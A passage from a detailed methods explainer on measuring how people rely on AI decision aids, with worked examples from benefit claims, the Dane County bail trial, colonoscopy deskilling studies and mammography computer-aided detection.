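Here the hit rate is the share of invalid claims refused, and the false-alarm rate is the share of valid claims refused. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For officers alone, d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.125) = 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82.

A manager could instead tell unaided officers to refuse whenever they are in doubt. If they lower their threshold for refusal until they catch 85% of invalid claims, but are no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones, d′ stays at 1.82 and they wrongly refuse about 22% of valid claims instead of 12.5%. If the trial were scored only on sensitivity (the share of invalid claims caught), this instruction would look as good as introducing the AI.

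In the study of strokes that are hard to see on a scan, the AI caught far more strokes than unaided readers did, but its d′ was lower (1.6 compared with 1.9) because it raised so many false alarms. Readers who used the AI reached a d′ of 2.3, so they did more than adopt its low threshold for reporting a stroke.

In the study of children's X-rays, d′ rose from 0.7 to 1.4 with the AI, although the radiologists caught no more affected children. But these values come from pooled results, and pooling readers with very different thresholds lowers d′. The drop in one radiologist's false alarms would raise the pooled d′ even if no individual read the images any better. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ for each person and average the results. If someone catches every problem, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. The formula also assumes that both sets of impressions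 follow bell curves with the same spread, which is only roughly true of most tasks.

### Why agreement is a poor score

The officers with the AI agreed with it in 92% of their decisions, but unaided officers reached the same answer as the AI in 81% of cases. The 92% agreement rate is therefore not enough to show well-judged reliance, even though the AI is right 90% of the time. Showing officers the advice produced 204 extra agreements, 156 with right advice and 48 with wrong advice.

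If 84 of the 204 had been with right advice and 120 with wrong advice, the agreement rate would still be 92%, but the officers would have made 36 fewer correct decisions with the AI than without it.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Even counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice can give contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers often conclude that people rely on it too little. But in many of the same experiments, most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

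The method uses cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, because those are the only cases where the person has to choose between the two. Suppose officers disagree with the AI on 100 claims. In 60 of them, the AI has seen the whole file and is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, the file contains a letter that only the officer can read, and the AI is right 25% of the time.

| How the officer chooses | Right out of 100 |
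|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 42 |
| Always follows the AI | 58 |
| Follows the AI only where there is no letter | 78 |
| Follows the AI 70 times, on the best cases for doing so | 73 |
| What the officers actually did, also following it 70 times | 62 |

The baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, which gives 58 right answers. The benchmark is 78, the most anyone could expect from using all the available information. Ideally, officers would have followed the AI 60 times, but they followed it 70 times. Somebody who followed it 70 times and chose the cases perfectly would get 73 right, so relying on it too often lost them five correct answers. They lost another 11 by following it on the wrong cases, which left them with 62.

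Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They divide each by the 20 points between baseline and benchmark, which gives 25% and 55%. In this example, a warning to trust the AI less would recover at most five of the 16 lost answers. Teaching officers to look for the letter could recover more.

Measuring the loss in correct answers also keeps researchers from worrying about harmless differences. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, it doesn't matter how often the person follows the AI.

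Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than the benchmark would, but this added very little to the loss. Telling them to be more sceptical would therefore probably have achieved little, even though the original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much.

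In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even perfect choices between their answers would barely have beaten copying the AI. No way of presenting the advice could have made the person and AI together much better than either one alone. Researchers can use a pilot to detect this problem before recruiting hundreds of participants.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. These opposite effects may help explain why asking for a person's own answer first has had mixed results.

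The benchmark is difficult to estimate, however. If every case is unique, there are no similar cases from which to estimate how often the AI is right. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues assume that a perfect decision-maker could have known every outcome in the data. This sets the benchmark too high, so some unavoidable errors count as poor discrimination. They also calculated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions. The method also requires an unaided answer for every case and a final answer that matches either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't suit tasks where people estimate a percentage and can settle on a number between their own and the AI's.

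### When nobody learns the right answer

All these measures need a right answer, but sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. In US courts, a judge may release an arrested person on a promise to return or demand cash bail. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime after release without it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the known outcomes therefore come from people whom judges considered safe enough to release, rather than from a random sample.

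Using old files doesn't remove this problem. For example, a trial built from a bank's records of repaid loans leaves out everyone the bank turned down.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for comparing judges with and without an algorithm despite the missing outcomes. The data come from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, new crime and violent crime. A pending charge, for example, adds three points to the new-crime score. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the assessment in a random half of hearings. The published analysis covers 1,891 people, and Imai's slides for a talk on the method (2025) list what happened to them.

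| | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released without cash bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

("Released" is a simplification, since some people given cash bail paid it and went free, and some released on a promise stayed in jail for other reasons.)

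A judge can make two kinds of error here. The first, which can be observed, is releasing someone without cash bail who then commits a crime. This method defines every such release as an error, and these errors fell by 1.1 percentage points with the algorithm. The second is demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime without it. Nobody can count those cases, but random assignment makes it possible to calculate how their number changed.

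Because chance decided which hearings got the assessment, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Every such person either gets that release, which the records show, or gets unnecessary bail, which they don't. The two shares add up to the same total in both groups, so if one rises, the other must fall by the same amount:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

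Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7. When the two changes are added, errors fell by about 1.7 points in total after rounding. The total error rate in either group is unknown, but we can compare the groups without it.

This fall could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from a 9-point fall in errors to a 5.5-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for people's characteristics, found no significant improvement for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates. They call their estimates relatively precise, but an interval of about seven points either side could still include a useful benefit. They present the results as an illustration of the method, because these cases made up only about 40% of the trial.

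The judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could, a statistically significant rise. The trial would have looked like a success if it had been scored by agreement.

### The algorithm without the judge

The algorithm did not decide any cases in Dane County, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended in each. If it recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, they can tell from the records whether the algorithm or the judge was right. This is harder when the algorithm recommended release and the judge demanded bail, as happened in 89 of the 943 cases decided by judges alone.

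Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range. At one end, nobody in those 89 cases would have committed a crime and the algorithm was right every time, while at the other, everybody would have and the judge was right. Switching one case from the algorithm being right to the judge being right changes the difference in their errors by two, so the range is about 19 percentage points wide. Combining information from both halves of the trial narrows it to 15 or less.

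Even so, the researchers could conclude that the algorithm alone would demand unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges. Whether it would make worse decisions overall depends on how serious each error is. They score a decision-maker by

cost = share of wrong releases + w × share of unnecessary bail

where w is the seriousness of one unnecessary bail decision relative to one wrong release. For new crime, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if w is at least 1.78. If the two errors are equally serious, the result is inconclusive. A longer 2024 version of the paper reports that for violent crime the judge does better once w reaches 0.35.

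Given the same facts as the points system, Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. But this is a weak test of what AI could do, because the model is old and the judges could also read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from a defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

### What the bail trial measured

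The county mainly hoped that better-informed judges would reduce crime, missed court dates and time in jail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The assessment changed some decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the group with the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't measurably change either.

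Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The assessment may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The bail decision may also hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

If cash bail has little effect on whether people offend, even perfect decisions could barely have reduced crime, and an outcome measure could not have revealed a real improvement in judgement. That possibility also weakens the definition of a right decision in Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, which counts cash bail as right if the person would have offended without it, even if they would also have offended with it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that a definition accounting for what the person would do in both cases would need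 stronger assumptions.

The method also assumes that the assessment affects people only through the judge's choice between release and cash bail. But lawyers on both sides saw the assessment too, and judges could order monitoring or drug testing. If high scores led to closer monitoring of people who were released, some might have behaved differently, and the calculation of unnecessary bail would be slightly wrong.

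### How many errors, and how many people?

A small trial can fail to reveal a serious weakness, even if its results look perfect. Suppose people catch all 60 planted errors, and the results are independent. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 4.9%, so a perfect result does not rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut for estimating how common an unobserved event could be. If it has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. To show that people miss fewer than 1% of errors, a trial would therefore need about 300 independent errors with none missed.

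A trial of how people respond to a first, unexpected failure gets only one result from each person. To estimate the share who notice to within d, with 95% confidence, a trial needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people, where p is the true share. The result is largest when p is 50%. For a margin of ten percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 people. A margin of five points would need 384. If 90% of people notice the failure, 35 people would be enough for the ten-point margin, but researchers rarely know that in advance.

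Comparing two versions of an aid takes more people, because both results are uncertain. With 96 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, a trial needs about 93 people per group.

### Many decisions by the same person

Asking each person for many decisions costs less than recruiting more people. But researchers learn less about officers in general from 40 decisions by one officer than from one decision by each of 40, because a careful officer tends to be right throughout. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation that comes from differences between people. If officers are right 80% of the time on average, a correlation as low as 0.05 means that their individual rates have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

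If each person makes m decisions, the trial needs more decisions than a trial of independent ones by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

With 20 people, 40 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The 800 decisions therefore carry as much information as about 271 independent ones.

| People | Cases each | Decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
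|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 271 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 323 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 542 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the information, but doubling the cases per person increases it by only a fifth. Twenty people cannot provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent decisions, however many cases they judge.

The correlation is usually a guess. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a 2026 guide, gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. If 20 people each decide 40 cases, their 800 decisions are equivalent to 576 independent ones at a correlation of 0.01, and to 91 at 0.20. Both sources describe the correlation among learners in a group rather than among one person's decisions, so a pilot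 with the intended staff would provide a better estimate.

The formula applies when researchers want a single rate, such as the share of wrong advice that officers reject, or when each person works in only one condition. It doesn't apply when everyone works both with and without the AI, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* gives a more general formula, in which the design effect is 1 − correlation if each person makes half their decisions in each of two conditions. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 0.95, so the 800 decisions would be slightly more informative than 800 independent ones.

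In the ultrasound trial, 13 physicians each read 750 images with and without the software. With a correlation of 0.05, the 9,750 readings with the software would carry only as much information about physicians' average accuracy as 254 independent readings. But the trial can measure the improvement from the software much more precisely if the software helps everyone equally. If it helps some physicians and hinders others, more physicians are needed to measure the average effect.

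### Many readers and many cases

The design effect also doesn't account for participants usually judging the same cases. If one claim contains a misleading letter, most officers may get it wrong, and asking more officers about that claim doesn't show how common such letters are. Radiologists call this kind of trial a multi-reader, multi-case study. Its analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples, because a hospital wants to know about other doctors and other patients.

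In practice, statisticians fit a model that estimates how much the AI's effect varies from reader to reader and from case to case. For the claims trial, the uncertainty of the average effect is roughly

(standard error)² = (spread between officers)² ÷ officers + (spread between claims)² ÷ claims + remaining chance

Suppose the AI's effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points between officers and 20 points between claims, after allowing for the planned mix of right and wrong advice. If chance in the individual decisions adds 1.25, the variance of the estimated gain with 48 officers and 80 claims is 25 ÷ 48 + 400 ÷ 80 + 1.25 = 0.5 + 5.0 + 1.25, or about 6.8. The standard error is the square root of that, 2.6 points, and the 95% margin is 5.1 points either way. The invented results showed a gain of 5.6 points, so the true gain could be anything from about half a point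 to nearly 11.

Most of that uncertainty comes from variation between claims. Doubling the number of officers would reduce the margin only from 5.1 to 4.8 points. Using 160 different claims, with each officer still deciding 80, would reduce it to about 4.1. Leaving this variation out of the analysis would give a margin of 2.6 points, but that margin would apply only to the 80 claims in the trial.

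The agency's second main outcome is harder to generalize from, because the protocol contains only four valid claims that the AI wrongly recommends refusing, each seen by 24 officers with the AI. Suppose officers with the AI refused these claims in 60 of 96 decisions, and unaided officers refused them in 36 of 96. This would show that the AI misled officers about those four claims, but it would be much weaker evidence that the AI's next wrong refusal recommendation would mislead them too.

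The agency can fix this cheaply by running the AI on more old claims before the trial. At an error rate of 5%, the AI would make about 100 real mistakes on 2,000 claims. Giving different mistakes to different officers would test a much wider range of the AI's errors without adding to any officer's workload. The researchers would need to match each officer who sees a mistake with an unaided officer who decides the same claim, and the senior adjudicators would have more answers to check.

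## How can a trial detect behaviour that changes with use?

In the benefits agency's trial, each officer decides only 40 claims with the AI. After a year, officers might trust it more, ignore it, or know which of its recommendations to doubt, so their hundredth assisted decision may differ from their first. Most researchers don't look for this change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the aid more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after researchers removed the aid. An AI tool found and screened the papers and one person checked the extracted data, so the count may be slightly off.

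### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two groups' average results in the same period. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, people who have never had the aid are right 70% of the time, and people using it for the first time are right 80% of the time. Those who have used it from the start are right 74% of the time, and those who used it from the start but have just lost it are right 66% of the time.

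| Effect | Groups compared | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Assisted from the start − never assisted | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate (δ) | Assisted for the first time − never assisted | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Assisted from the start − assisted for the first time | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Skilling (λ) | Assisted until now, then unaided − never assisted | 66 − 70 = −4 |

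The first-time users' result cancels out when the immediate and habituation effects are added, so

τ = δ + Δ, or 4 = 10 − 6.

A one-day trial of this aid would show a gain of about 10 points, but after six months of use the gain would be four. If the organisation then tested its experienced users with and without the aid, it would find a gain of 74 − 66 = 8 points. That is twice the real benefit, because the users' unaided work has become worse than if they had never used the aid.

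An aid's immediate benefit can shrink with use for opposite reasons. People may have started to accept everything it recommends, or they may have tired of it and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users to find out which. Planted errors would also help distinguish overreliance from underreliance. Sometimes an aid does harm at first and becomes useful with practice. A short trial would lead an organisation to reject such an aid, when the organisation only needed to train people before they used it on real cases.

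Comparing new and experienced users in the same period separates habituation from everything else that changes over time. Suppose the aid's benefit is 12 points in the first month, when everybody is new to it, and four points for the same users in the sixth. If first-time users gain 10 points in the sixth month, habituation accounts for six points of the eight-point decline, and something else, such as a change in the cases, accounts for the other two.

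A skilling effect can be negative even if nobody got worse. If everyone in the example was right 60% of the time at the start, both unaided groups improved, but the people who never had the aid improved more.

### Why assigning the aid case by case can mislead

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers decided at random for each case, or each block of cases, whether the person would see the aid's advice. This largely cancels out differences in skill between people, but the usual analysis assumes that seeing advice on one case does not affect how the person decides the next.

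Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that when one person decides many cases, it is doubtful to assume that their decision in one case is unaffected by which other cases have scores. In the Dane County bail data they examined, a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore scores available for only half the cases, but use them if every case had one.

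Raji and Liu model three ways in which a judge's willingness to follow the scores could change during a trial. It could rise with the share of cases that have a score. It could fall as more scores indicate high risk, because the judge can act on only a limited number of them. It could also fall as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes. In a simple version of the first model, the judge follows the scores only if more than a certain share of cases, say 60%, have one. A trial that provides scores for half the cases would then show no effect, even though providing them for every case would change many decisions. An earlier analysis of the bail data found no sign that one case affected another, but the researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

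The bias can be large even if people adapt gradually. Suppose that in the example above, habituation and skilling grow in proportion to the share of cases in which people have the aid. People who have it in half their cases then show half of each effect, so their accuracy is 80 − 3 = 77% with the aid and 70 − 2 = 68% without it. The measured benefit is nine points, but the benefit of using the aid for every case is four. The trial overstates the benefit because its users are less habituated than they would be in real use, and because their unaided accuracy, which serves as the baseline, has already fallen.

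Running the trial for longer doesn't solve this. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the bias for three patterns of behaviour, assuming for simplicity that there was no skilling effect. In one pattern, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the bias approaches

−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with the aid, a is the AI's accuracy and b is how much full use raises the rate of agreement. If people have the aid in half the cases, the AI is right 90% of the time and full use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −8 points. The trial understates the benefit here because even blind agreement improves accuracy when the AI is right nine times out of ten.

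If people instead follow the AI less after seeing its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit. In a long trial of this kind, the bias is greatest for an AI that is right 75% of the time. The bias is smaller for a more accurate AI because it makes fewer mistakes that could put people off, and smaller for a less accurate one because it matters less whether people follow it.

### Staggered starts and stops

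Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to measure all four effects. Hospitals already use stepped wedge trials, in which different groups start a treatment at different times. The double version adds groups that stop at different times. Their example has 20 decision-makers and five periods. That makes ten schedules, so the simplest version puts two people on each.

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
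|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | – |
| Start in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in period 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in period 5 | – | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
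| Stop in period 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 4, the "always" group and the people who will stop in period 5 have both had the AI throughout, so researchers can combine them. They can also combine the "never" group with the people who will start in period 5, since none of them have had the AI yet. The four comparisons for that period are:

- global effect: the four people assisted throughout, minus the four not yet assisted
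- immediate effect: the two people who start in period 4, minus the four not yet assisted
- habituation effect: the four people assisted throughout, minus the two who start in period 4
- skilling effect: the two people who stop in period 4, minus the four not yet assisted

The other eight people, who started or stopped earlier, contribute nothing to these estimates. For the global effect, the number of useful participants falls from 20 in the first period to 16, 12, 8 and finally 4. If the researchers instead gave ten people the AI throughout and the other ten no AI, all 20 would contribute in every period. That trial would measure the global effect more precisely but couldn't measure the other three effects.

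Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case error across the four effects. For 20 people, their formula puts about three in the "never" group, two or three in the "always" group, about two on each starting date and one or two on each stopping date.

Twenty people are enough to illustrate the design but far too few for a useful trial. Suppose each person decides 200 cases per period, and people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Comparing a group of two people with a group of four then gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, too wide to detect the four-point loss of skill in the example. With 200 people split in the same proportions, the margin would be about three points.

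Case-by-case assignment is biased but has less random error than the double wedge. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to see which came closer to the true global effect overall. When full use raised agreement with the AI by 20 percentage points, the double wedge did better with about 175 decision-makers or more. It needed about 833 when the rise was 10 points and 3,678 when it was five. The median trial in their review had 89. Researchers with a group of that size who want only the global effect should probably give each person the aid either always or never.

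The design also assumes that participants don't influence each other. Doctors who have lost the aid may hear from colleagues who still have it, so a hospital might have to put whole departments on the same schedule. The aid must stay the same throughout the trial and recommend a single decision. Language models don't meet these conditions, because their answers depend on what the user asks and they can adapt to the user over time.

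### Did AI make endoscopists worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence of skill loss among doctors who use AI comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists examine the large bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well they search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months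 after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 after the change.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Judged only on the period after it arrived, the AI would have seemed to raise detection by 2.9 points. But even with the AI on, endoscopists detected adenomas in fewer patients than they had before they used it. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a fall in unaided detection may have led earlier randomised trials to overstate the benefit of such software. Twenty of those trials found an average gain of 8.1 points.

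A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the decline, because anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Measuring AI's effect on skill requires a comparison group of similar endoscopists who worked without AI in the same months, and this study had none. The study of 747 pilots likewise had no comparison group from less automated aircraft.

The workload changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists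 spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose, which would raise it. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 barely changed the result. However, the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in risk.

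The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the overall decline is probably too narrow to describe endoscopists in general, because it treats the colonoscopies as independent even though just 19 people performed them.

The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures not falling significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because one of them, adenomas found per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, stayed the same, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a similar decline.

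Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that three months could undo decades of experience and thought the endoscopists might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggested that endoscopists who expect the AI to mark growths may watch less closely for them and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining. They recommended regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

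A trial with staggered stops could help distinguish a habit from a lost skill. If endoscopists had only got used to waiting for the AI's marks, their detection should recover soon after the AI was permanently removed. A real loss of skill would probably last longer. The people in the double wedge who stop using the AI in period 2 work unaided for four periods, so researchers could follow their recovery. However, the four standard comparisons use only the first of those periods.

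### What happens when people lose the AI

In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion* still found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

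| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. But the experienced group's result is also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The two studies may also both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

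The randomised evidence comes mostly from people learning or practising simple tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed access without warning before the last three problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of those final problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

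That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they instead based exclusions on a test that everyone took beforehand without the AI. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77% but was still statistically significant.

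The six-point gap is a negative skilling effect by Wang and Baiocchi's definition. But the comparison group had worked through 11 problems alone, so the gap may reflect practice that the AI users missed rather than skill they lost. Effort may also explain part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, and nobody's pay depended on their answers. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of use.

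Anthropic's trial with 52 software developers also measured learning rather than the loss of old skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 50% on a quiz about the work afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

An organisation can't detect such losses by monitoring assisted work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help solved 0.22 fewer puzzles per minute when they later worked alone, while those who had not asked solved 0.15 more. Participants chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the difference, but the assisted scores of those who asked overstated what they could do without it.

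To settle the question for colonoscopy, researchers could randomly assign centres to start and stop using the AI in different months, with some never using it. An event like the suspension of Poland's screening programme would then affect centres both with and without the AI. The trial would have to be large. If each endoscopist did 40 unaided colonoscopies in the month of the comparison, and results from the same endoscopist had a correlation of 0.05, detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 60 endoscopists who had just lost the AI and 60 who had never had it. Because whole centres are assigned, the trial would need more endoscopists if those at the same centre tend to get similar results. It would need fewer if researchers measured everyone's detection rate beforehand.

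## Do small-trial results hold in wide use?

Few organisations could run a trial large enough to settle the colonoscopy question, so most will rely on small ones. Mammography is a good test of how far to trust small studies, because radiologists have used two generations of computer help and researchers have studied both in everyday screening.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne (2000) tested it on 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found only at a later screening. In a blinded review, panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these had warranted a recall. The software correctly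 marked 89 of the 115, and Burhenne concluded that it could have prevented 77% of these misses.

But the 77% describes the software alone, and a mark prevents a miss only if the radiologist acts on it. Burhenne also compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after they got the software, and found no significant increase (8.3% before, 7.6% after). The lack of an increase looks reassuring, but it also suggests that the radiologists were dismissing nearly all the marks, perhaps including some correct ones.

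In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 difficult mammograms with and without marks made by detection software. Other radiologists had passed these images as normal, but 31 of the women developed cancer before their next screening. With the software, the 19 caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. The software made them readier to recall women but no better at telling which women had cancer (their d′ was about 0.5 with and without it).

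The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and puts the yearly cost of CAD at over $400 million.

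Evidence from ordinary practice came later. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes how Joshua Fenton's team examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. The seven facilities that adopted CAD during the study recalled 32% more women and did 20% more biopsies with it, with no clear gain in early detection. Fenton's team had only 156 cancers to analyze from after the change, so it could not rule out a useful rise in sensitivity.

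Lehman and colleagues had far more data: 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. They found no gain from CAD on any measure. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings both with and without it. Each table cell gives the result without CAD and then with it, and d′ is calculated from the other two columns.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | d′ |
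|---|---|---|---|
| Study with 19 radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Seven facilities, before and after CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.5 → 2.4 |

Judged by d′, the small study predicted the later results fairly well. Anyone who looked only at the ten-point rise in cancers caught would have expected far too much. (Fenton's team also ran an adjusted analysis of all 43 facilities, which found significantly lower accuracy with CAD.)

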